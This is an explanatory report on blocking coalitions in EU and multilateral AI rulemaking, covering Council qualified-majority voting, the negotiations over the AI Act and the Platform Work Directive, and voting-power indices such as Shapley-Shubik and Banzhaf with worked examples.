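# Blocking coalitions and voting power in multilateral AI rulemaking

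## What is a blocking coalition, and who votes on binding AI rules?

A blocking coalition is a group of members whose refusal can stop a decision under the voting rule. The idea comes from the study of voting in committees and parliaments, and it applies to any body where several parties decide together, from a company board to the UN Security Council. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because states have begun to write binding AI rules jointly. In each body where they do this, some group of states can stop a text that most of the others want, and in a few bodies a single state can.

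People tend to use "veto" for three different kinds of power. A state can have the legal power to block a rule, alone or with partners, even if it never uses it. It can win concessions because other states expect it to block. And where a rule binds only the states that join, a state that can't block it can still bargain by threatening to stay out, since an AI treaty without the countries that host the main AI companies would achieve little.

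### A committee of three

A committee might have three members, A, B and C, whose votes weigh 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. A proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a threshold. A group is a winning coalition if its votes alone reach the threshold, and a losing coalition if they don't. A group can block a proposal if the votes of everyone outside it fall short of the threshold, which happens whenever the group's own weight is greater than 7 minus the threshold. A blocking coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to block.

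| Threshold | Smallest winning coalitions | Minimal blocking coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | A |
| 5 | A with B; A with C | A; B with C |
| 6 | A with B | A; B |
| 7 | A with B and C | A; B; C |

If A has 4 votes, B has 2 and C has 1, a threshold of 4 lets A decide everything, and B and C cannot stop A even together. With a threshold of 5, A needs a partner. B and C can then block as a pair, because their 3 votes exceed 7 − 5 = 2. They are still a losing coalition, as most blocking minorities are, because they cannot pass anything on their own. B has twice as many votes as C but no more power, because each is equally useful to A and each needs the other to block.

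At a threshold of 6, B can block alone, and C has no power because its vote never changes the result. At 7, everyone must agree, so C can block alone, as A can. Who can block depends on the threshold as well as the weights. As the threshold rises, C goes from no power to half of a joint veto, back to no power, and then to a full veto.

This happened to Luxembourg under the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958. Ehin (2025) recounts in *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* that the treaty gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, with 12 of the 17 votes needed to adopt a decision. Because the other five states all had an even number of votes, they could muster 10 or 12 but never 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never make the difference in reaching 12.

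### The decision rules in use

The Council of the European Union (the Council), where ministers of the 27 member states vote on laws, is the most important body for AI law so far. The Council's *How does the Council vote?* sets out its three voting rules. A simple majority requires 14 states and is used mainly for procedural matters. Unanimity gives every state a veto and is used for subjects that governments consider sensitive, such as foreign policy, indirect taxation and the admission of new members. Everything else, about 80% of legislation and all the AI laws discussed here, requires a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU population.

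A proposal must pass both tests, so a group can block it by making it fail either one. Any 13 states can block a proposal, however small they are, because only 14 would remain to vote in favour. A smaller group can block it through the population test, but only if the group includes at least four states. EU law calls a blocking coalition in the Council a "blocking minority".

An abstention has the same effect as a no vote because both percentages are calculated from all member states and the whole EU population, not from the votes cast. If 14 ministers voted for a law, one voted against and 12 abstained, the law would fail. Abstentions therefore count towards the blocking minority, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. A government whose parties disagree about a law can obstruct it by abstaining. However, under Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European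 Union, in the consolidated text of the European Union (2016), abstentions do not prevent a measure from being adopted when unanimity is required.

Outside the EU, states mostly negotiate by consensus, which means that the chair asks for formal objections and declares the text adopted if no participant raises one. As with unanimity, any participant can block the decision, but it has to object openly, because silence allows the text to pass.

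After a treaty is adopted, each state decides under its own constitution whether to ratify it, which means accepting it as binding. A state that refuses normally keeps only itself out. Its refusal stops the treaty for everyone only if the entry-into-force threshold (the number or kind of states that must ratify before the treaty binds anyone) cannot be met without it. EU laws do not need ratification. Once the Council and the European Parliament adopt a law, it also binds the governments that were outvoted. A government that dislikes a draft EU law therefore looks for partners to block it, whereas in a treaty negotiation it could simply decline to join.

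### How an EU law passes, and where states can stop it

Most EU laws, including AI laws, go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Council and the Parliament must agree on an identical text. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, took three years to get through it.

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the law. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021.
2. The Council works out its position. National officials go through the text in a working party, the member states' ambassadors take up the political disputes in a committee called Coreper, and ministers settle the rest. They often adopt a "general approach", a political line that shows the Parliament where the Council is heading. For the AI Act they did so in December 2022.
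3. The Parliament settles its own position, which serves as its negotiating mandate. It voted on the AI Act in June 2023.
4. Negotiators from the Council, the Parliament and the Commission meet behind closed doors in a trilogue and look for a common text. They reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023.
5. The Council presidency, the member state that chairs the Council for six months and negotiates for it, brings the deal back to Coreper. The ambassadors approved the AI Act in February 2024.
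6. The Parliament and the ministers vote formally. They did so in March and May 2024.

A proposal can formally go through three readings, but the bargaining happens in trilogues, which the treaties do not mention. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 973 trilogue meetings in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, when 86% of proposals passed at first reading.

A group of states can intervene most easily at step 2, while the Council's text is still open to change. The presidency wants a position that a qualified majority will support, so it watches for groups large enough to block that position. According to *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day*, the negotiators' main goal is to find out whether a blocking minority exists, and the answer determines when the presidency proposes adoption. The Commission also has some leverage, because the Council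 can amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's will only by unanimity, apart from a few exceptions late in the procedure. But the Commission may alter its own proposal at any time, so that a compromise needs only a qualified majority.

During the trilogue, 26 of the 27 governments are absent from the negotiations and influence them through the presidency. The presidency cannot usefully concede anything that the ambassadors will later reject, so a group of governments can change the text without a vote by telling the presidency that it will withhold support.

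Coreper's approval of the finished deal is the last serious opportunity to block it. A 2012 note from the Council of the EU on agenda wording lists the item as "Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement". The ambassadors do not formally vote; they indicate how their ministers will vote. But about two-thirds of the items on ministers' agendas arrive already agreed, Ehin reports, and ministers generally adopt those without debate. The text is fixed by this stage, so any change means reopening the deal with the Parliament. States still try to block deals this late. Ehin cites Germany's last-minute resistance in 2023 to phasing out combustion engines and its unexpected abstention in 2024 on a law about companies' supply chains. Germany cannot block alone under qualified majority, so such moves succeed only if enough other governments also withhold their support.

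The published votes show little of this. Ministers who expect to lose tend to join the majority, which Ehin's sources call "shadow voting", and most decisions pass without a formal vote. After a hard negotiation, the result may be near-unanimous whether a few states got much of what they asked for or got nothing and gave up.

### What happens if nobody agrees

Whether a party gains from blocking depends on the default outcome, which is what applies if the parties reach no agreement. Suppose that in the earlier committee of three, with a threshold of 5, A is home to a chatbot company. B and C want a safety test for chatbots and need A's votes. If no law on chatbots exists, A can refuse and its company carries on as before, so B and C have to offer A something. Now suppose an older law bans all chatbots from 1 January unless the committee agrees on a test. A has the same votes and can still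 block, but blocking would now shut down its own company, so A has to offer B and C something.

"If no agreement is reached, the law is not adopted", according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. In 2023, deadlock would have left the EU without a general law on AI, which a government that thought the draft too strict could accept. In 2026, the EU negotiated the AI omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act and postponed some of its duties. Deadlock then would have kept the AI Act's original deadlines in place and hurt the governments that wanted more time.

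### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act applies to AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, wherever the developer is based. As adopted in 2024, it grades uses of AI by risk. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified harm. It permits "high-risk" uses only if the provider manages risks, keeps technical documentation, makes human oversight possible and shows that the system conforms to the rules before selling it. High-risk uses include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. Lighter duties apply elsewhere. For example, chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.

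A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can be used for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. In 2023 most people in the debate called them "foundation models". Their developers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes are those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, must also test for and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces this chapter, not the national authorities. The 2023 dispute was about these models, while the 2026 dispute was about industrial products containing AI, so different companies had something at stake each time.

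### The national AI champions

A national AI champion is a domestic AI company, or an industry that uses AI, whose interests a government treats as national interests. Governments do this partly for jobs and partly because they worry about relying on foreign technology. Fortune (2026) describes a wave of "sovereign AI" efforts, in which countries back local companies and infrastructure as an alternative to American and Chinese technology. *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to shut foreigners out of its most capable models, and that the company said it would comply.

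Mistral, a Paris-based developer of large language models, is the clearest case. Landauro and Howcroft (2026), in *Mistral valorisé à environ €21 mds après une levée de fonds*, call it the French champion. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the state of Luxembourg among the investors. The Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, identifies it as the European Commission's fund. The Commission, which proposes EU laws on AI and polices general-purpose models, therefore backs an investor in one of the companies it polices. Mistral's policy playbook, *European AI*, asks for clearer documentation requirements and defined systemic-risk thresholds for general-purpose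 models, and for a general reduction in overlapping digital laws.

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was Germany's counterpart. In late 2023, while the AI Act was in trilogue, it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, though part of that was research and business commitments. In 2024 it stopped competing to build ever-larger language models, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. The Canadian company Cohere announced in April 2026 that it would combine with Aleph Alpha, and the two signed terms in September. Soltys (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, says the deal still needed regulators' approval and the companies expected to close it before the end of the year. Cohere's shareholders would hold about 90% of the combined company, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. Aleph Alpha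 is still releasing products, including Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry that dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) covered in October. The German government supports the takeover and plans to be an anchor customer, so a company can apparently keep much of its standing as a national champion after most of its ownership has moved abroad.

Siemens and Bosch are champions of the other type, established industrial groups that use AI in their products. Siemens, in Munich, builds factory automation and trains. Bosch, near Stuttgart, makes car parts, household appliances and power tools, and its investment arm, Bosch Ventures, took part in Aleph Alpha's 2023 funding round. Both remain independent German companies. The rules on general-purpose models matter less to them than the high-risk duties, which can apply in addition to the safety law their products must already meet.

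### Where states have negotiated binding rules

Governments have discussed AI at many summits, but only a few forums have tried to produce rules with legal force.

| Forum | Subject | Agreement needed on the text | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024) and AI omnibus (2026) | Qualified majority in the Council, plus a majority in the European Parliament | All 27 member states, including any that voted against |
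| Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states | Framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (2024) | Consensus among the negotiating states, in practice | States that ratify |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty | Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons | Consensus | States that consent to any resulting protocol |

The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on AI, and no state has a veto there, but those resolutions are not binding, so the table omits the Assembly.

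## Which small groups of states can block an EU law on AI?

In November 2023, during the trilogue on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models. The three had 47.07% of the EU population, more than the 35% a blocking coalition needs, but they could not have blocked the law in a vote on their own because such a coalition must also include at least four states.

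### The four-state condition

Article 16(4) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets the qualified majority at 15 states with 65% of the population. It also requires a blocking minority to include at least four members, "failing which the qualified majority shall be deemed attained". If only three states refuse, the law passes even when the other 24 fall short of 65%. This condition is meant to stop a handful of the most populous states from blocking a decision, according to the Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers*.

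A proposal can pass with the support of either at least 15 states that have at least 65% of the EU's population, or at least 24 states regardless of population (Petróczy and Csató, 2026, *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*). To block it, a group of fewer than 13 states therefore needs at least four members and more than 35% of the population.

The Council of the European Union recalculates the population shares every year. Its *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) gives Germany 18.59%, France 15.16% and Italy 13.32% for 2023. If those three had voted against the AI Act and the other 24 states in favour, it would have been adopted with the support of states holding 52.93% of the population. No law could have passed in 2023 with a smaller share, since no other three states are as populous. If Malta, with 0.12%, had joined the three, the group would have had four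 members and the law would have failed. The 13 smallest states could also have blocked the law, with 9.56% of the population.

Press reports credited the three large states with a veto they did not have. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* cited an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group as saying that they could form a blocking minority, and placed the vote in the "Council of Europe", a different organisation. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) inferred from their opposition that statutory rules on foundation models would not win a qualified majority. That forecast had some basis, since the three needed only one of the other 24 states, of any size, to block the law. But they would have had to persuade that state, which could have asked for something in return.

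The three did have a weaker right, known as the Ioannina compromise. *The Impact of Brexit on EU Council Voting*, a 2019 briefing from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), explains that states with at least 55% of the population needed for a blocking minority can object to a decision. The Council must then look for a satisfactory solution within a reasonable time. The threshold is 19.25% of the EU's population (55% of 35%), so Germany alone falls just short, but any two of the three large states exceed it. PISM expects the mechanism to delay unwelcome laws in practice, not to stop them.

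### The trios that have the people but not the numbers

Based on 2023 populations, 21 of the 2,925 possible groups of three EU states have more than 35% of the EU population but still cannot block a law.

| Two of the members | Third member | Trios |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | Italy, Spain, Poland, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Czechia, Sweden, Portugal, Hungary, Austria, Bulgaria or Denmark | 14 |
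| Germany and Italy | Spain, Poland, Romania or the Netherlands | 4 |
| Germany and Spain | Poland | 1 |
| France and Italy | Spain or Poland | 2 |

Germany, France and Finland narrowly miss the list. Together they had 34.99% of the EU's population in 2023, about 49,000 people short of the 35% threshold. Any fourth state, even Malta, could have supplied both the missing people and the extra vote. Germany, France, Ireland and Malta come even closer, but they cannot block either. Their published shares add up to exactly 35.00%, but the underlying populations leave them just under 10,000 people short. Close cases therefore have to be calculated from the full population figures.

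The list also changes from year to year. The table below uses the 2023 figures and those for 2024 (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827*, 2023) and 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427*, 2025).

| Year | Population that Germany and France need from partners | Smallest single state that supplies it | Trios above 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
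| 2023 | 5.59 million | Denmark | 21 |
| 2024 | 5.28 million | Slovakia | 23 |
| 2026 | 6.12 million | Bulgaria | 20 |

Researchers often ignore the four-state condition. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) cites an earlier count, based on older population figures, of 19 cases in which it applies, and leaves the condition out of its calculations because it hardly affects the results. That is reasonable when a study averages over all 134 million possible coalitions, but it would be a mistake in an account of the AI Act, because the three governments that objected formed one of the few groups to which the condition applies.

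### Which four states can block

Of the 17,550 possible groups of four member states, 529 have enough population, on 2023 figures, to block an EU law. All 529 are minimal blocking coalitions, because no group of three states can block. Each includes at least two of the five largest members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland).

Germany belongs to 460 of the 529 groups, France to 341 and Italy to 226. France and Germany can block a law especially easily together, because 274 of the 300 possible pairs of partners from the other 25 states would be enough. The remaining 26 pairs all consist of small states, such as Ireland and Malta.

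Only 69 blocking groups of four states exclude Germany, and France belongs to 67 of them. The other two consist of Italy, Spain and Poland with either Romania or the Netherlands. Germany therefore has many possible partners if it wants to stop an AI law, while France needs either Italy or both Spain and Poland to form a group of four without Germany.

In January 2024, after negotiators had reached a deal on the AI Act, it seemed that its opponents might find the fourth state they needed to block it. EDRi's *Council to vote on EU AI Act*, from a network of digital-rights groups, reports that France and Germany tried to assemble a blocking minority. PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* reports that Austria also had reservations, about data protection, and that Italy had not disclosed its position. On the 2024 figures,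 Germany, France and Austria had 35.84% of the EU's population, which was enough for a blocking minority, but they were one state short. With Italy, they would have had 49.1% of the population and enough states to block the Act.

On 30 January the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Germany would support the deal, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* reported. France, Austria and Italy then had at most 30.38% of the EU population between them. Adding a small state would no longer have been enough to form a block, and only Spain or Poland was large enough to complete one. The ambassadors approved the AI Act unanimously on 2 February, according to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*.

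### A law that four states did block

Two weeks later the ambassadors rejected a different deal, on the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Its most disputed part is a legal presumption that workers the platform controls are employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

Another chapter regulates algorithmic management, the use of automated systems to monitor workers and make decisions about them. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note to ministers, summarises the chapter. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, and a human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can also demand human review of automated decisions.

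Negotiators first reached a deal on the platform work directive in December 2023, but it failed in Coreper on 22 December. *EU deal on platform workers falls apart, pushing law into limbo* (Liboreiro, 2024) names nine states that opposed it: France, Czechia, Ireland, Greece, Finland, Sweden, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Those nine had 25.93% of the EU's population, so they could not have blocked it alone. Germany kept silent, which observers took as a sign that it would abstain. Its share would have brought the group to 44.52%.

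Belgium, which took over the Council presidency in January, negotiated a second deal with the Parliament on 8 February. The December text had set common criteria for when the presumption applied, but the February text left each state to design its own presumption, provided that it worked in practice. The Spanish government called the new version "weak and unambitious" in a statement annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Draft minutes* (2024). The opponents had already won a substantial change, although the chapter on algorithmic management survived. The governments' dispute over employment status was still delaying the rules on AI at work.

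The second deal failed on 16 February. Liboreiro reports that Germany, Greece and Estonia abstained and France said it could not support the text. Agence Europe's *Digital platform workers, Member States once again reject provisional agreement* names the same four states and adds that Spain and Italy, whose positions had been in doubt, decided to support the deal. On the 2024 figures, the four states had 36.44% of the population, and all four were needed to block the deal.

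| State | Share of the population | Share of the other three without it | Other states that could have taken its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.72% | 17.73% | None |
| France | 15.11% | 21.33% | None |
| Greece | 2.31% | 34.13% | 16 |
| Estonia | 0.30% | 36.14% | All 23 |

If Germany had supported the law, the other three states would have fallen far short of the population needed to block it. If Estonia had supported it, the other three would still have had more than 35% of the EU's population, but the law would have passed because a block needs at least four states. Estonia, with 1.4 million people, was therefore as necessary to the block as Germany, with 84 million, but it was much easier to replace. Any of the 23 governments on the other side could have taken Estonia's place, while no single one could have made up for losing Germany or France.

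Coreper rejected the deal again on 8 March. Both attempts failed "by a very small margin", according to the Council's note. The Belgian presidency then took the unchanged text to the employment ministers on 11 March. Agence Europe's *Member States' employment and social affairs ministers finally agree* reports that Estonia accepted it there and Greece followed, in what the Belgian minister called a "last minute surprise". Either change of position would have been enough to end the block, because the three remaining states would have been too few. Losing Greece would also have left them with less than 35% of the population. Belgium therefore needed to win over only one small opponent and could leave both large ones unconvinced.

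Only France and Germany did not support the deal on 11 March. The German labour minister had to abstain because the liberals in the governing coalition opposed the directive. France objected to the substance, but said it could support the text later if the Council attached an addendum.

Ministers approved a political agreement on the directive on digital platform workers in March, and the Council adopted the law on 14 October 2024. By then France was in favour and only Germany abstained, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts directive on digital platform workers* (2024). AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, overstates what happened. It describes France as having voted against and calls the result historic because no EU law had previously passed against the votes of both Germany and France.

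### What Brexit changed

Small groups such as the one of February 2024 could rarely have blocked a law while the United Kingdom was a member. Before the UK left, the political scientist Marcin Kleinowski wrote a program that listed the minimal blocking coalitions of four to eight states in an EU of 28 members and in one of 27 (*The impact of Brexit on the member states' ability*, 2019). The number of such coalitions with four states rose from 7 to 325 without the UK.

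The main reason is the combined population share of Germany and France, which PISM puts at around 29% before Brexit and more than 33.5% after. Before Brexit, they needed two partners with about 6% between them, which was hard to find without another large state. All seven of the old four-state coalitions in Kleinowski's count included both Germany and Romania. Now the two partners need little more than 1% between them, so almost any two will do. The number of states with which Germany could form a blocking coalition of four rose from 9 to all 26.

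Brexit eliminated some possible blocking coalitions of many medium-sized and small states. In Kleinowski's count, the number of seven-state coalitions fell from 7,673 to 6,895, and the number of eight-state coalitions from 19,985 to 17,085. But Brexit also made the largest members harder to outvote. If Germany and France both refuse a proposal, at least 20 other states must support it, and if Germany and Italy refuse, at least 18 must. If all three refuse, the other 24 must all agree.

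PISM's briefing gives similar counts for four-state coalitions after Brexit, with 323 for Germany, 201 for France and 125 for Italy. A full list based on the 2023 populations gives much higher figures of 460, 341 and 226, because it includes coalitions that the other counts leave out. Kleinowski excluded any coalition with more than two states of over 30 million people, which today are the five largest members. PISM does not mention such a restriction, but its figures make sense only with one.

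| How the coalitions are counted | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four-state blocks, 2023 populations | 460 | 341 | 226 |
| At most two of the five largest states, 2023 populations | 324 | 212 | 110 |
| PISM, after Brexit | 323 | 201 | 125 |
| Kleinowski, after Brexit | 315 | 195 | 127 |
| PISM, before Brexit | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Kleinowski, before Brexit | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Before Brexit, Germany, France and the UK had about 42% of the EU's population, according to PISM, so they could have blocked a law with any of the other 25 members. Germany therefore belonged to at least 25 four-state blocking coalitions, not eight. The remaining small differences between PISM and Kleinowski probably come from different population data.

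Kleinowski left out coalitions that include three of the large states because they seem unlikely to form. The Commission writes its proposals with the large states in mind, and he found no case in which three of them had refused to support a proposal that the Council decided by qualified majority.

But this also removes every coalition that contains Germany, France and Italy, the three states that objected to part of the AI Act in 2023. They objected during negotiations and all three eventually supported the law, so the episode does not contradict Kleinowski's finding about votes. But it shows that three large governments can threaten to withhold support together, which his count cannot measure.

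The restriction also makes Spain and Poland look weaker than they are. Kleinowski finds 12 four-state blocks for Spain and one for Poland, while the full list for 2023 has 124 and 110. Both can join many small blocks, but nearly all of these include two other large states. Their usefulness as partners in a dispute over AI depends on whether such a group seems realistic.

Kleinowski (2024) recounts in *Elephant in the Room* that governments negotiating the Lisbon Treaty were particularly concerned with which states could block together. They used a simple measure, a state's population share divided by the share needed to block. On the 2024 figures, Germany would supply 53% of the population needed to block and Estonia less than 1%. Kleinowski agrees with earlier criticism that the measure is naive. The Platform Work vote illustrates the problem, because Estonia was as necessary to the block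 as Germany.

### What enlargement would change

New members would change both ways of blocking. Ehin considers three enlargements: Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia (30 members), the six Western Balkan countries (33 members), or both groups (36 members). Under the present rule, the number of states that can block regardless of population would rise from 13 to 14 in the first case, 15 in the second and 17 in the third.

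The post-communist states would gain the most from enlargement. The 11 current members have about 22% of the EU's population, so they cannot block a law by either number of states or population. In the three enlargement scenarios there would be 14, 17 or 20 of them, enough each time to block by number alone. Ehin also concludes that they could block in every scenario. Central and Eastern European governments could then stop an AI law together, even if every large western state wanted it. They would have to stay united, however, and in the smallest enlargement they could not block if even one of them defected.

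Every million new EU residents would raise the population needed to block a law by 350,000. Germany and France can now block with almost any two small states, because on the 2026 figures they need only 6.12 million people from their partners. If the EU grew by 20 million, they would need 13.12 million and would lose that option. Among current members, only Italy, Spain, Poland, Romania and the Netherlands could supply that many people alone.

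Enlargement would affect Germany, France and Italy together much less. They would keep more than 35% of the EU's population until it passed 605 million, compared with 452 million now, and none of Ehin's scenarios comes near that. The three would still need a fourth state to block a law, and they would have more small states to ask.

Ukraine would be an important coalition partner if it joined the EU. Kovács and colleagues calculate that it would have the fifth-greatest voting power in a Union of 36 members, and that every current member would lose some power. If only the Western Balkan countries joined, the smallest current members would gain power even though their share of the EU's population would fall.

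Governments may also change the thresholds before they admit new members. In September 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed requiring 60% of states and 60% of the population to pass a law, as Petróczy and Csató recount. With 27 members, 11 states could then block a law by number, two fewer than now, but a smaller group would need more than 40% of the population. France, Germany, Greece and Estonia could not have blocked the Platform Work Directive under that rule. France, Germany and Italy would still have had enough population to block the AI Act, though they would have needed a fourth state if the reform kept the four-state condition.

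## How is voting power measured, and what do the measures miss?

Lists of blocking coalitions show which groups can stop an AI law, but they are long. Using 2023 populations, Germany belonged to 460 blocking coalitions of four states. A power index condenses such a list into one number for each state. The usual indices measure a priori voting power, which is the power the voting rule gives a member, regardless of what members want. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether such numbers belong in the study of the EU.

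### Pivots and swings

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed their index of voting power in 1954. Suppose the members of a committee vote for a proposal one after another. The pivot is the member whose votes bring the total to the threshold for passing it. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible voting orders in which that member is the pivot.

In the committee from the start of the report, A has 4 votes, B has 2, C has 1, and the threshold is 5. These three members can be ordered in six ways.

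| Order of joining | Votes after each step | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4, 6, 7 | B |
| A, C, B | 4, 5, 7 | C |
| B, A, C | 2, 6, 7 | A |
| B, C, A | 2, 3, 7 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 5, 7 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 3, 7 | A |

A is the pivot in four orders out of six, so its index is 2/3. B and C have 1/6 each. For larger bodies there is a formula:

φ(i) = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of members, and the sum runs over every losing coalition, of size s, that member i would turn into a winning one by joining. The coalition's members can join before i in s! orders, and the remaining members can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders.

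The Banzhaf index counts the winning coalitions in which a member is critical, meaning the coalition would lose without that member, regardless of the order in which members join. In the committee, the winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and all three. A is critical in all of them, while B is critical only in the first and C only in the second. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) recounts that the British statistician Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946. Hardly anyone noticed, and the American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

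Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, also counted each coalition once, but separated the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Power to prevent is the chance that a member could, by switching sides, have stopped a proposal that passed. Power to initiate is the chance that a member could have rescued a proposal that failed.

In the measures below, c is the number of winning coalitions in which a member is critical, W is the number of winning coalitions, and L is the number of losing coalitions, including the empty one.

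| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | φ, as above | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf measure | c / 2<sup>n−1</sup> | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf index | c / total of all members' c | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Power to prevent | c / W | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to initiate | c / L | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The Banzhaf measure is the probability that a member's vote makes a difference to the outcome. The Banzhaf index rescales this measure so that the members' shares add up to 1, which allows comparisons between members under one rule but not between two rules. Felsenthal and Machover illustrate this with three members who have one vote each. Each member's index is 1/3 under both simple majority and unanimity, because the three are identical. But the Banzhaf measure falls from 1/2 under majority to 1/4 under unanimity, because members have fewer chances to make a difference.

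Coleman's two measures explain the fall. Moving from majority to unanimity doubles each member's power to prevent, from 1/2 to 1, and cuts its power to initiate from 1/2 to 1/7. In a body of 27 that decides by unanimity, every member has a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/134,217,727. Coleman's measures are therefore more useful for studying blocking than the better-known indices, which combine the two kinds of power.

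### Which index fits which situation

In 1977 Philip Straffin showed that the choice between the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices depends on how votes are assumed to be related. Petróczy and Csató summarise his two models. Under independence, each member has its own probability of voting yes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to each member tossing a coin. A member's chance of deciding the outcome then equals its Banzhaf measure. Under homogeneity, all members share one probability p, also drawn at random, which varies because some proposals appeal to nearly everybody and others to almost nobody. A member's chance of deciding the outcome then equals its Shapley–Shubik index.

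Suppose each member of the committee independently votes yes with probability p. A's vote decides the outcome unless B and C both vote no, so the probability that it is decisive is 1 − (1 − p)². At p = 1/2 this is 3/4, which is A's Banzhaf measure. Its average over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 2/3, which is A's Shapley–Shubik index. B's vote decides the outcome only if A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability p(1 − p), so B's Banzhaf measure is 1/4 and its Shapley–Shubik index is 1/6.

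Petróczy and Csató prefer homogeneity for the Council because support from some governments makes support from others more likely. That seems right for routine legislation but fits less well when a proposal splits governments into camps. Under the same voting rule, A's vote would decide only half the time if B and C had the same kind of AI industry and always voted alike, but every time if they were rivals and always voted against each other.

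Felsenthal and Machover regard the Shapley–Shubik index as an estimate of a member's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves, and the Banzhaf measure as an estimate of a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. An AI law applies to winners and losers alike, and an exemption that helps Mistral takes nothing away from Siemens, so on this view the Banzhaf and Coleman measures suit AI legislation better. The two approaches often give similar numbers.

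Adding up the scores of several states is a mistake with any of these indices, because a pact to vote together changes the voting game for every member. In Felsenthal and Machover's example, the six-member Council of 1958, France, Germany and Belgium had Banzhaf measures of 5/16, 5/16 and 3/16. These add up to 0.8125, but if the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc's measure would have been 0.75. Similarly, the Shapley–Shubik indices of France, Germany and Italy in today's Council add up to 43.16%, but that sum does not show what the three could do together in the negotiations on the AI Act.

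### The Council in numbers

Petróczy and Csató describe the Council's rule as a combination of three weighted voting games. In the population game, each state's weight is its population and the threshold is 65% of the total. In the other two, each state has one vote, and the thresholds are 15 and 24 states. The three games combine into one rule:

v = (v<sub>population</sub> and v<sub>15</sub>) or v<sub>24</sub>

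The 24-state game represents the condition that a blocking minority needs at least four members. The paper also mistakenly gives "v<sub>population</sub> and (v<sub>15</sub> or v<sub>24</sub>)" as an equivalent formula. Any 24 states are also at least 15, so this formula always requires 65% of the population and loses the four-member condition. The mistake does not affect the paper's results, because the calculations omit that condition.

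The table gives some of the paper's Shapley–Shubik indices, based on the population shares that the Council adopted in December 2022 for 2023. The last column shows by how many percentage points each index would change if the calculation included the four-state condition.

| State | Population share | Shapley–Shubik index | Effect of the four-state condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.59% | 17.87% | −0.21 |
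| France | 15.16% | 13.60% | −0.18 |
| Italy | 13.32% | 11.69% | −0.06 |
| Poland | 8.41% | 6.84% | −0.02 |
| Belgium | 2.60% | 2.62% | +0.02 |
| Malta | 0.12% | 0.83% | +0.03 |

Malta's share of voting power is seven times its share of the population, because it counts as a full state in the 15-state test. The seven largest states, down to the Netherlands, each have a somewhat smaller share of power than of population.

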